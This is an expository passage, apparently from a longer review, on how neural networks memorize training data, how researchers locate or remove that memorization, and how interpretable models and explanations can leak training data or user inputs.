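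For trained language models, the most detailed explanation covers just two memorized associations, the "np" in "import numpy as np" and the "pd" in "import pandas as pd", both standard lines in Python code. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, studied them in a model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. They split the weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the activations and adds another in response, and looked for a small set that could reproduce the two endings. They found 248 pieces, of which some mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas and the rest for both.

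To test the result, the researchers swapped the outputs of matching NumPy and pandas pieces in one attention layer and one MLP layer. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. Researchers can therefore trace at least a short, simple memorized association through a real language model.

Here, such an explanation is also much longer than the table, which has only two lines. Even 248 pieces may be a simplification. In a smaller model, the method found 77 pieces for the same two endings, while an earlier decomposition of the whole model had used 1,708. The gap is partly because the method can merge pieces that always act together on such a narrow set of inputs.

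Models also use some general mechanisms to recite longer memorized passages. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the circuits that start and continue a recitation. Circuits that could start a recitation could also continue it, but others could only continue one. The mechanisms that prevented recitation transferred well between types of text, while those that triggered it depended more on context. A person might therefore explain how a model starts and stops reciting without explaining how it stores the words.

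Fact retrieval is less tidy in larger models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined 2,000 facts in each of two 8-billion-parameter models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. For each fact, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer correctly. The sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and the layers were often not consecutive.

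In over 80% of cases, the researchers found another set of layers that worked, usually a longer one that ended deeper in the network. An explanation that covers only one set may therefore be incomplete, and blocking that set may not stop the model from recalling the fact. However, it is unclear whether the models ever use the other sets when nobody interferes with them.

### Training examples at the corners of a polygon

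Anthropic's toy model from 2023 is small enough to draw. Henighan and colleagues trained it to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into two and then rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The input is x, the two hidden numbers are h, and the rebuilt list is x′. W is a grid of weights with 2 rows and 10,000 columns, Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of 10,000 offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each of the 10,000 numbers in x stands for one feature. It is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a typical example has about ten active features. The researchers scaled every example to length 1. Training reduces the sum of the squared differences between x and x′, averaged over T training examples.

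Two numbers cannot represent 10,000 features properly, but they can represent a few training examples. When each example has ten active features, only about one pair of examples in a hundred shares a feature, so the network can treat each example as a single unit. For small training sets, the researchers plotted the two hidden numbers for every example, and the points formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. When they plotted the two weights for each feature, the points were scattered without order.

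The geometry shows how the network can rebuild its examples. Suppose that no two examples share a feature and that every corner is a distance r from the centre. When the network receives one example, it also sends a signal to the features of the neighbouring examples, because their corners are only 360/T degrees away. The offsets have to cancel the unwanted signal and leave the right one intact, which is possible if

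r² (1 − cos(360°/T)) ≥ 1

r must be at least 1.2 for five examples and at least 22.5 for a hundred. Each extra example therefore requires larger weights and greater numerical precision. With unlimited precision, the network could memorize any number of examples that share no features.

The scattered features contain the training data. In this idealized case, a feature that occurs in only one example has a weight vector that points towards the corner representing that example, with a length proportional to the feature's value in it. Anyone who groups the features by direction can rebuild the examples from the weights alone, so interpreting the model this way also reveals its training data.

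The assumption behind the joint remedy holds here, because the data that an attacker could recover is the same data that makes the features look messy. But the network would be unreadable only to an overseer who looked just for general features, since it is simple to understand as a set of stored examples.

### Between memorizing and generalizing

With several thousand examples, the network instead represents five of the features as the corners of a pentagon and largely ignores the other 9,995. It rebuilds most inputs badly, but what it learns also applies to new examples.

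Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, neither the features nor the training examples formed a clean shape. The network also did worst on new examples in this range, which is a form of double descent. Its average loss rose to about 1.01, slightly worse than the loss of exactly 1 it would have had by outputting only zeros. The least readable networks were therefore those partway to learning general features, and networks that stored every example were easier to read. If large models behave similarly, reducing their memorization a little could make them harder to interpret.

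Two outside researchers repeated the experiment and published their results alongside the original. Adam Jermyn saw the same three stages, but his middle stage ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples, with losses as high as 5,000. Neither he nor the Anthropic researchers could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn found similar shapes with a tenth as many features and lower sparsity. He also found double descent with other loss functions.

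Jermyn also found that networks with two hidden numbers changed to general features when each feature appeared about ten times in the training set. If a feature is active in one example in 1,000, that takes about 10,000 examples. Changing the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made no difference. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden numbers.

It is also unclear why the network stops memorizing. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) observes that a network trained on many examples might lack the capacity to store them, or that training might fail to find a way to do so.

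A similar change can happen during a single training run. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tracks a small network learning addition modulo 53. The network used many overlapping features while it was memorizing answers, and their number dropped sharply when it learned the rule. Because the network and the task stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that memorization can increase this overlap. But the evidence comes from one small network, and Elimadi's experiments with GPT-2 Small showed that fewer features need not mean a smaller circuit.

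A model can also store examples alongside general features. Jermyn trained the toy model on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn general features, and included one example five times. The repeated example occupied one corner of the pentagon, and general features occupied the other four. With only two or three copies, the network behaved as it had without repetition. An overseer who assumed that all five directions represented general features would misread one of them. The same could happen in a language model whose training data contains many copies of a passage. Telling the two kinds of direction apart would be much harder there because the model has thousands of dimensions instead of two.

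## Whether memorized data can be separated from the rest of a model

In Jermyn's version of Anthropic's toy model, someone who knew which corner of the pentagon held the repeated training example could delete it and leave the general features alone. If large models also store memorized data separately, developers could remove it without harming other abilities, and people could study those abilities without explaining the data. Recent edits to trained models remove much of the memorized text with a modest loss of ability, but nobody has shown that these edits make a model easier to explain.

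### Sorting weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) look for the weights that a model uses to recite text. They use curvature, which measures how steeply the loss climbs when the weights move away from their trained values. A direction is sharply curved if a small change to the weights along it raises the loss a lot, and flat if even a large change raises it only a little.

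Earlier research had linked memorized examples to sharp curvature in the loss. When a model reproduces a passage exactly, small changes to certain weights spoil the match, so the loss on that passage rises steeply. But different passages depend on different directions in weight space, so a direction used for memorization is sharp for one example but flat on average. Suppose one of 1,000 training examples has a curvature of 100 in its own direction, and the other 999 have none there. The average curvature in that direction is only 0.1. A direction that all the examples use, with a curvature of 2 for each, has an average of 2, which is twenty times as high.

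Merullo and colleagues use this difference to edit the weight matrices in MLP layers:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each matrix W, record the activations a that go in and the gradients g at the output, which measure how much a small change in each output number would change the loss.
2. Average the products of these numbers to get two covariance matrices, A from aaᵀ and G from ggᵀ. They record which activations, and which gradients, tend to be large together.
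3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. These are the separate directions in which the activations (vⱼ) and the gradients (uᵢ) vary. Each has an eigenvalue (μⱼ or λᵢ) that measures how strongly.
4. Pair every uᵢ with every vⱼ. Each pair defines a component of W that responds to vⱼ and writes to uᵢ. Its size is uᵢᵀWvⱼ, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ.
5. Rank the components by curvature, keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, such as 60%, and delete the others.

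The product λᵢμⱼ is large when typical text strongly activates a component whose output has a large effect on the loss. It is an approximation, but an exact calculation for a matrix with 10 million weights would need a table of 100 trillion entries.

The ranking distinguished memorized text from ordinary text. In one late layer of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly.

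### What the edit removed from a language model

The researchers then edited three of the model's 32 layers. They tested it on training passages it had been able to recite, giving it 64 tokens and checking the next 48. They also tested it on famous quotations, where it had to supply the last eight tokens. They compared this edit with two others. BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to disable. The other edit, which needs no data, uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into components and rank them by size.

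| | Unedited | Curvature | SVD | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Quotations completed exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet had learned from passages like those in the first row and did much worse on the quotations. The curvature edit needs no list of such passages, although the researchers used known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit. The edit's rise in perplexity amounts to about 0.26 bits per token, a noticeable loss of general skill.

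The SVD edit did about as well on this model, so most of the benefit did not depend on measuring curvature. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a version with 1 billion parameters, which completed 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

After the curvature edit, the model still reproduced 8.8% of the training passages with at least 75% accuracy. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompt, the average length of an exact match doubled from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They do not claim to have fully removed any memory.

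The edit affected other abilities very unevenly.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

In one arithmetic problem about the number of sheep in three cities, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. The edit lowered the model's score on a set of hard mathematics questions from 23.4% to 15.8%, but hardly changed its score on computer science questions from the same collection.

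Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model memorized sums or computes them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Either would look flat on average, because a flat direction is one that most text doesn't need. The edit therefore removes rarely used components, which support more than memorized passages. If a developer used it to protect privacy, the model would also lose its ability to do arithmetic, which involves no personal data.

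The model mostly retained common facts. Accuracy on frequently mentioned relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78%. This pattern could help protect privacy, since most private individuals appear in few documents. It helps much less with oversight, because the model keeps most of the widely known facts that it can produce only from memory.

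### Wrong labels in image models

The separation was cleaner in an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after giving 10% of the training images random labels. Before the edit, the model gave the memorized label for 81.6% of the mislabelled images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

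The model must have kept most of what it needed to recognize the mislabelled images, even while it gave the wrong answers. The memorized labels also held no useful knowledge for the edit to destroy, since a random label helps with nothing else. Memorized text can be useful, though, because a user may want a quotation or a rare fact.

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of edit on small image classifiers, measuring each layer's curvature exactly. They added 500 images of random noise, each with an arbitrary label, to CIFAR-10. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer, the network classified ordinary images almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they restored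 directions, so no cut-off could separate the two.

The result also depended on which data they used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, they mislabelled 10% of the training images. When they measured curvature across the whole network using only correctly labelled images, the sharpest directions favoured the true task. When they included the mislabelled images, the separation largely disappeared, although it persisted in some layers. A developer with a mixed training set may not know which examples are correctly labelled.

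Bernstein and colleagues also distinguish this kind of edit from unlearning, which aims to make a model forget particular data. Deleting flat directions weakens memorization in general but gives no control over which examples the model forgets, so a company asked to delete one person's record would need a more precise method.

### Earlier attempts to find memorized data

Before the curvature work, researchers had tried to find the parts of a network that hold a particular fact or passage. Pratyush Maini and colleagues found in 2023 that memorized examples in image classifiers depended on a few neurons spread over several layers. The same year, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that the layers where a language model seemed to store a fact were a poor guide to which layers to edit to change it. In 2024, Ting-Yun Chang and colleagues tested several ways of finding the neurons responsible for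 a memorized passage. The methods had some success, but the neurons they found were not necessarily specific to that passage.

An edit can stop a model from reciting a text by breaking any step the recitation needs, so stopping the recitation doesn't prove that the edited part held the text. Merullo and colleagues changed only MLP layers, but *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, also suppresses word-for-word memorization.

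Memorized data is difficult to separate partly because ordinary text is harder to isolate than the random strings researchers often plant. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on 20,000 short children's stories plus 100 items repeated 128 times. In one version the repeated items were ordinary stories, and in the other they included random tokens. They then used two standard methods to find the neurons responsible and switched those neurons off. Removing the ordinary stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing the random tokens did, and one of the methods removed the random tokens well but removed the stories poorly.

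A story shares its vocabulary, grammar and plot with the rest of the training data, so a network can store it partly by adjusting features it already has. Ghosal and colleagues proved that training a simplified two-layer network does not produce the solution that keeps memorized data separate. Training tends to find solutions with small weights, and reusing existing features takes less weight than building new ones.

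*Reason to Rote*, the study of models that memorized wrong answers to sums, provides further evidence of reuse, because the model worked towards the right answer before replacing it with the memorized one. At one layer, the activations for a wrongly labelled sum pointed to the correct first digit about half the time and to the memorized digit only about 10% of the time. At the next layer, they almost always pointed to the memorized digit.

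A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, a model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then whom Drew has a crush on. If it has memorized a wrong answer to the whole question, it doesn't need to identify the mentor. But when the researchers erased the information about the mentor from the activations, the models also became worse at producing memorized wrong answers, though less so than at producing correct ones.

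A model can rely on its general machinery to recall memorized data, even if that machinery works without memorization. The addition model, for example, could lose most of its memorized errors and still add correctly, so a person could explain how it adds while ignoring those errors. Memorized stories may be harder to remove than wrong sums because they fit the model's general patterns, while wrong sums contradict them.

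### Setting neurons aside during training

If ordinary training mixes memorized data with everything else, developers could try to keep the two apart from the start. The obvious method is to update only certain neurons when training on repeated documents, and only the remaining neurons when training on all other documents. Ghosal and colleagues tried this and found that the model learned more slowly, because most of the network could no longer learn general patterns from the repeated documents. Deleting the reserved neurons afterwards also harmed the model, since the other neurons had trained alongside them and come to depend on their output.

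Memorization Sinks proposes a method of the same name, in which every document trains a set of shared neurons. These make up 70% of each MLP layer in the main experiment, and the other 30% form a pool. Each document has an identification number that switches on about three in ten of the pool neurons and switches off the rest, with the same selection each time the document appears. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

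The method uses the way networks forget. When a model sees a repeated document, every active neuron can store some of its details. The shared neurons are always active, so training on other documents tends to overwrite the details they stored. The selected pool neurons are inactive for most other documents, so they keep more of the details. When the document appears again, the pool neurons already help the model predict much of it, so training does less to store it in the shared neurons again. General patterns still build up in the shared neurons because many documents reinforce them. Since each pool neuron is usually off, the rest of the network cannot come to depend on it.

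In the children's stories experiment, an ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. After the researchers deleted the pool from a model trained with Memorization Sinks, its loss on those stories was about 66% of that of a model that had not memorized them. It performed about as well on new stories as the ordinary model.

The researchers also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text plus some repeated stories. Deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models still benefited from the repetition, doing at least as well on new stories as models that saw each story only once. Larger models lost less general ability than smaller ones.

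Closing half the gap still leaves a good deal of information about the repeated stories in the shared neurons, and the researchers have not tested whether a determined attacker could extract it. The method also requires repeats to have the same identification number. It still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong number, but it isolated much less at 50%. On the web, the same address may appear on fifty differently worded pages. Unless a developer gave all fifty the same number, the shared neurons would probably learn the address as if it were a general pattern.

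Another method separates the two kinds of learning without giving them different places in the network. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, split a set of sensitive records in half and fine-tune a reference model on one half. They then fine-tune the model they want to use on the other half, and compare the two models at every token:

advantage = log p(token | model) − log p(token | reference)

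Both models can learn how a diagnosis follows from symptoms, so that knowledge gives neither an advantage over the other. A patient's phone number appears in only one half of the training data, so the model trained on that half is better at predicting it. Training penalizes any advantage above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 in natural-log probability per token, a ten-token phone number could become at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as under the reference model, provided that every token stayed within the limit.

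In tests on student essays and clinical cases, memorization fell almost to the level of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness. The method needs no labels for sensitive text, but it has the same weakness as Memorization Sinks because it treats anything that appears in both halves as shared knowledge.

The same researchers also varied how hard the task was to learn without memorizing. They trained models to give a job applicant's portal number, which a hidden rule determined from other details in the application. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and had memorized almost nothing by the time validation loss reached its minimum. When the rule was too hard to find, they memorized the numbers instead. One model can therefore use a general rule to produce the same number that another has memorized, so a list of sensitive items can't show in advance which ones a model will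 memorize.

### Switching off features for personal data

Sparse autoencoders offer a more direct approach. If one of their features represents email addresses, a developer could switch it off. Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, tried this on two language models that they had fine-tuned on emails from Enron, a collapsed American energy company. They used 13,200 prompts that asked for particular people's email addresses. The smaller model, Gemma2-2b, gave the right address in 5.15% of cases.

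The researchers picked the features that were most active on text containing email addresses. Switching off 2,000 of the autoencoder's 65,536 features cut leakage to 0.01%, while average accuracy on three sets of general questions fell only from 58.5% to 58.1%. Switching off 2,000 of the model's own neurons cut leakage just as far, but accuracy fell to 55.4%. The autoencoder's advantage was smaller with another technique, which pushes activations away from a direction associated with personal data. The best version of this technique eliminated leakage with 58.2% accuracy when it used the autoencoder, compared with 0.03% leakage and 58.1% accuracy when it didn't.

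This doesn't show that the features held the memorized addresses. They were the features most active on email addresses in general, so switching them off may have made the model bad at writing any email address. The general questions would not have revealed that problem, because answering them doesn't require writing one.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested whether such features matter more than arbitrary ones. They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes, each ending in a name, patient number, phone number and email address. They then chose the autoencoder feature that most reduced the probability of the correct answer when they reversed its effect, doing this for each type of data at three layers of each model, for 36 cases in total. They compared each chosen feature with random changes of the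 same size.

In 17 of the 36 cases, changing the feature made the personal data clearly less probable, which is the usual sign of success. Only one case passed a stricter test, which also required the correct tokens to fall in the model's ranking and the feature to have at least five times the effect of a random change. Any large enough disturbance can make a model worse at recall, and in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, random changes suppressed all four types of data more than the chosen features did.

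It is possible to pass the test, but only one case did, for names in a middle layer of a Llama model. There, the chosen feature had nearly 2,000 times the effect of a random change, and scores on three sets of test questions (two medical, one general) moved by at most one point. In two of the cases that failed, scores fell by between 12 and 34 points.

Lee and colleagues changed one feature at a time, whereas Frikha and colleagues switched off up to 2,000 and counted the addresses the model actually revealed. Lee's later study therefore doesn't refute the reduction in leakage that Frikha found. Someone protecting privacy might accept any change that stops a leak, but an overseer who wants to know where the model stores the data can't rely on a feature that works no better than a random direction.

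### A theory of rules and facts

The experiments leave open whether a network must give up some general ability in order to memorize. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this question in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. Each training input is a list of d random numbers. For most inputs, a fixed rule sets the label to plus or minus one, depending on the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. For the remaining fraction ε, the label is plus or minus one with equal probability. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random, and the model has to both recall those labels and apply the rule to new inputs.

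A linear classifier, which has one weight for each number, cannot do both well. If its weights matched the rule perfectly, it would get half of the coin flips wrong. A kernel method, which is equivalent to an extremely wide network with fixed random features, can do better. It compares an input with every training example and adds up the results, using a measure such as

K(ρ) = rρ + sρ²

Here ρ is the similarity of two inputs, and r and s set the strength of the two terms. An input has a similarity of 1 to itself. Two unrelated inputs of 10,000 numbers each typically have a similarity with a magnitude of about 0.01, so ρ² is about 0.0001. For a new input, the squared terms almost vanish, while thousands of small linear terms can add up to the rule. When the model is given a training input again, the squared term for that input's own entry has its full strength and can supply the stored label.

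The best balance depends on how many labels are random. For a model that minimizes squared error, it is

r/s = 1 / (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The ratio is about 1.06 with 10% coin flips and about 0.69 with 20%, so the storage term must be stronger when there is more to store. At these ratios, the model recalls every coin flip and applies the rule as well as it would with any other kernel the theory covers. Spare capacity then lets it memorize without weakening the rule any further.

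In this model, the two abilities are almost separable. Deleting the squared term would barely change predictions for new inputs, but the model would lose its perfect recall. However, the random labels also disturb the linear term during training, and removing the stored labels afterwards would not undo this. By the theory's formula for very large training sets, making 20% of the labels random raises the error on new inputs by about 60%, while leaving out a fifth of the examples would raise it by about 12%.

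Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their own features. They trained each network on correctly labeled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,228 randomly labeled photographs of cars. They then froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularization. In a four-layer network, the version that did best on new cats and dogs also recalled the label of every car. In a two-layer network, the version that did best on new cats and dogs recalled fewer car labels than some other versions did.

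Cars look unlike cats and dogs, which may have made it easier to keep the random labels from interfering. Exceptions among the cats would have been a harder test. The researchers don't say which parts of a larger network, such as attention or MLP layers, would hold the facts. Their theory explains how rules and facts can coexist, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the facts in a trained language model.

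### Whether an edited model is easier to interpret

According to the third step of the four-step claim, a model should become easier to read after someone removes its memorized data. These studies could have tested that prediction, but neither compares the features or circuits of a model with and without its memorized data. Merullo and colleagues report recitation, perplexity and benchmark scores for their edited models, and Ghosal and colleagues report losses.

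The curvature edit may bring some improvement. It deletes components that aren't needed for most text, so the remaining ones may have fewer unrelated uses. The model might also need fewer overlapping features, as the small network did when it stopped memorizing and learned to add modulo 53.

The edit to OLMo-2 7B probably didn't make the model's reasoning easier to trace. It left 29 of the 32 layers untouched, most factual knowledge survived, and reasoning scores hardly changed, so the model probably still reasons in much the same way. The edited matrices are also still dense, and Gao and colleagues obtained small circuits only by removing most connections.

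A fair test would compare the smallest circuits that perform the same task equally well in the original and edited models. It would also need a third model, randomly damaged until its perplexity rose as much as the edited model's, since a circuit might shrink only because the model had become worse. The models in Memorization Sinks would allow a cleaner comparison because, with the pool deleted, they predict new text about as well as ordinary models. A difference in circuit size would then be harder to attribute to lost ability.

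## When showing how a model works also shows its data

Nobody has yet shown that removing memorized data makes a model easier to read. More is known about models that are easy to read from the start. Some of them reveal much of their training data to anyone who reads them, though they should have little to leak if memorization and opacity are one problem. Some explanations of hard-to-read models also reveal much of those models' training data.

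### Reading the training table from a decision tree

A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests to the input. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the prediction. Common software also prints the number of training examples that reached each leaf, and a reader can use these counts to work backwards to the training data.

Suppose a hospital trains a tree on six patients to predict who will be readmitted, using two yes-or-no attributes, smoking and diabetes. The tree splits first on smoking and predicts no readmission for non-smokers. It then splits the smokers by diabetes and predicts readmission only for those who have it. These predictions are right for all six patients. Each patient could have any of four combinations of attributes, so a reader who hasn't seen the tree lacks 2 bits per patient, or 12 in total, and the tree supplies 9 of them.

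| Leaf | Patients | What the reader still can't tell | Bits missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke | 3 | Which of them have diabetes | 3 |
| Smokes, no diabetes | 2 | Nothing | 0 |
| Smokes, has diabetes | 1 | Nothing | 0 |

The tree contains no names, but a reader may still be able to identify someone. A neighbour who knows that Ana was among the six and that she was the only one readmitted learns from the tree that she smokes and has diabetes.

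*Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) measures this kind of leak by dividing the reader's uncertainty about the table after seeing the model by their uncertainty before seeing it. A score of 0 means the reader can reconstruct the whole table, and 1 means the reader has learned nothing. The hospital's tree scores 3/12, or 0.25. The calculation treats every table that fits the model as equally likely, so a reader who also knows, for example, how common diabetes is among smokers could narrow down the possible tables further.

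The hospital could instead use a rule list, an ordered set of rules in which the first one that fits a patient gives the prediction. One rule predicts readmission for smokers with diabetes (one patient), and a default rule predicts no readmission for everyone else (five patients). The reader learns only that none of those five both smokes and has diabetes. That leaves three possible combinations for each of them, or about 1.58 bits, so the score is 7.9/12, or 0.66. The rule list makes the same predictions as the tree but leaks much less, because it doesn't separate groups that get the same prediction.

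Ferry and colleagues found a similar advantage for compact models in real data. They built trees and rule lists to predict high incomes from a sample of American census records, and reoffending from 7,214 records of offenders in Florida. For each task, they used two kinds of algorithm. A heuristic algorithm picks the best next question at each step without revising earlier choices. An optimal algorithm finds the most accurate model of a given size and proves that no other is more accurate. The optimal models consistently leaked less than heuristic models of the same accuracy, but they usually leaked more than heuristic models of the same size, because they packed more information about the data into the same number of questions.

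A limited version of the joint remedy therefore works for models this simple, because a shorter model with the same accuracy is easier to read and reveals less. But it still leaks information, and some people are much more exposed than others. The largest optimal rule lists for the census data removed less than 5% of the uncertainty about the least exposed people and more than 40% for the most exposed. In a tree, people at the end of a long branch are the most exposed, since each question along the branch can reveal one of their attributes.

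Every leaf in these experiments had to hold at least 1% of the training examples, so nobody was as exposed as Ana. Large leaves don't fully protect people, though. If forty people reached a leaf by having diabetes, a reader who knows that someone is in that leaf knows that person has diabetes. Leaving out the counts would hide more without changing any predictions.

Readability also helps a model's owner find such leaks. *SoK* (2023), a survey by the same researchers, observes that privacy faults are easier to detect in an interpretable model. The hospital can see that one leaf holds a single patient and fix the problem before publishing the tree. The developer of a large neural network has no such simple check.

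### Explanations of single predictions

A company that keeps its model secret may still explain individual decisions. One common kind of explanation lists a gradient for each attribute of the input, a number that measures how much the prediction would change if that attribute changed slightly. Training makes a model confident about its training examples, so their gradients tend to be small. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) uses this tendency for membership inference, guessing that a record was in the training set if the numbers in its explanation vary little.

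The attack worked on shopping records with 600 attributes and hospital records with 6,170. It did no better than guessing on datasets with 127 and 24 attributes, where the models were about as accurate on new records as on training records. Although the models trained on photographs had overfitted badly, the attack was also ineffective on them because gradients differ so much between images.

Even where the attack worked, an attacker who already knew the model's loss on a record learned nothing more from the explanation. Explanations therefore help an attacker most when a service hides the model's probabilities and returns only a decision with reasons.

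Later attacks are stronger, but it is often unclear how much the explanations contribute. In *SoK*, another survey, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, nine of them on membership inference. They argue that researchers should compare each attack with the same attack without the explanation. One attack on image classifiers alters the regions that an explanation marks as most or least important and tracks how the model's confidence falls. It scored between 0.915 and 0.931, where 0.5 is random guessing. But a version that chose the regions without an explanation also did much better than older attacks.

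Another kind of explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income on a loan application. The size of that change can reveal whether a record was in the training data, because training tends to push training examples away from the point where the decision flips. In one test on credit records, an attack based on the size of the change scored 0.679. It identified about 5% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In several tests on other data, the attack performed close to guessing.

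Better explanations may leak more. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports this for explanations that score attributes. Shokri and colleagues did no better than random guessing when they attacked explanations that average the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. But those copies don't look like real data, so these explanations may also be less faithful to the model.

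The conflict is not always severe. *DeepLeak* (Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods and reports that its countermeasures cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Companies have a legal reason to use such measures. *Explanations Leak* (2026) warns that if an attacker can identify people in the training data, the model is more likely to count as personal data under European Union law.

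### Explanations made of training examples

The most revealing explanations consist of training examples. An influence function measures how much a training example x affects the model's loss L on an input y:

influence of x on y = L(y, training without x) − L(y, training with x)

The service might show the user the five training examples with the largest influence, positive or negative. If y was in the training set, it is often one of the five, and the user then knows for certain that the model was trained on it.

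Shokri and colleagues tested this on simple classifiers, each trained on about 2,000 examples. The table gives the share of training examples that appeared in their own explanations.

| Group | Share of the dataset | Revealed when five examples are shown |
|---|---|---|
| All hospital patients | 100% | 63% |
| Patients aged up to 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| All photographs of dogs and fish | 100% | 24% |
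| Photographs that include birds | 0.6% | 84% |

An example's influence on its own prediction is essentially Feldman and Zhang's counterfactual memorization, measured in loss instead of accuracy. The records most at risk are therefore those the model could not have predicted well from the others. Minorities are often, but not always, at higher risk for this reason. In census data, the explanations revealed only 1% of people under 20, compared with 21% of everyone, because almost all people of that age have low incomes and the model can learn this without any one of them. Shokri and colleagues find the often higher risk to minorities troubling because one purpose of explanations is to protect minorities from biased decisions.

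This kind of leak doesn't depend on the model's capacity. The classifier for hospital patients had one weight for each of 127 attributes, plus a constant. At 32 bits each, that is 4,096 bits, or about 2 bits per patient, which is far too little to store the records. The explanations could still reveal most of the records because the explanations came from the stored training set. A developer could therefore train a model that memorizes almost nothing and still expose its training data through explanations. In Anthropic's toy model, by contrast, the weights contained the training examples.

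### What active units reveal about a user's input

Looking inside a model can also expose what its users enter. This problem is separate from training data leaks, and making a model memorize less would not solve it.

The evidence comes from systems that split a network between a phone and a server. The phone runs the first layers and sends the resulting activations to the server, which runs the rest. To save bandwidth, the phone can send only the largest 5% of the activations, with the value and position of each. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) tested whether the values or the positions reveal more. They trained a second network to rebuild the user's image from the values, the positions or both, and scored how closely the result resembled the original, with 1 for a perfect match.

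| What the attacker receives | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|
| Positions and values | 0.435 |
| Positions only | 0.428 |
| Values in random positions | 0.145 |
| Random positions, no values | 0.142 |

Almost all the recoverable information was in the positions. In a test with photographs of faces, the attacker's network used only the positions to reconstruct images of people who were not in its training data. A face-recognition system matched 20.8% of these images to the right person out of 211, compared with about 0.5% expected from guessing.

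An attacker who had the model but no similar images to learn from recovered very little from the positions. A company that tested only this weaker attack would wrongly conclude that the positions were safe to share.

The finding probably also applies to sparse autoencoders, though Hoefler and colleagues didn't study them. An overseer who records which features are active on each token keeps a list of positions. In Elimadi's experiments, about 32 of 12,288 features were active at a time, and specifying which 32 can take up to 317 bits. Identifying one token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes fewer than 16 bits. The list could therefore hold enough information to identify the token and much of its context, so a log of active features may need the same protection as the users' messages.

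### Tracing outputs to training documents

An overseer may want the same information that a privacy defender wants to hide. When a model gives a false or harmful answer, the overseer may be able to trace it to a memorized document. If the overseer has access to the training text, the simplest approach is to search it for passages that match the output word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the passage there, although it may have guessed the words or learned them from another copy.

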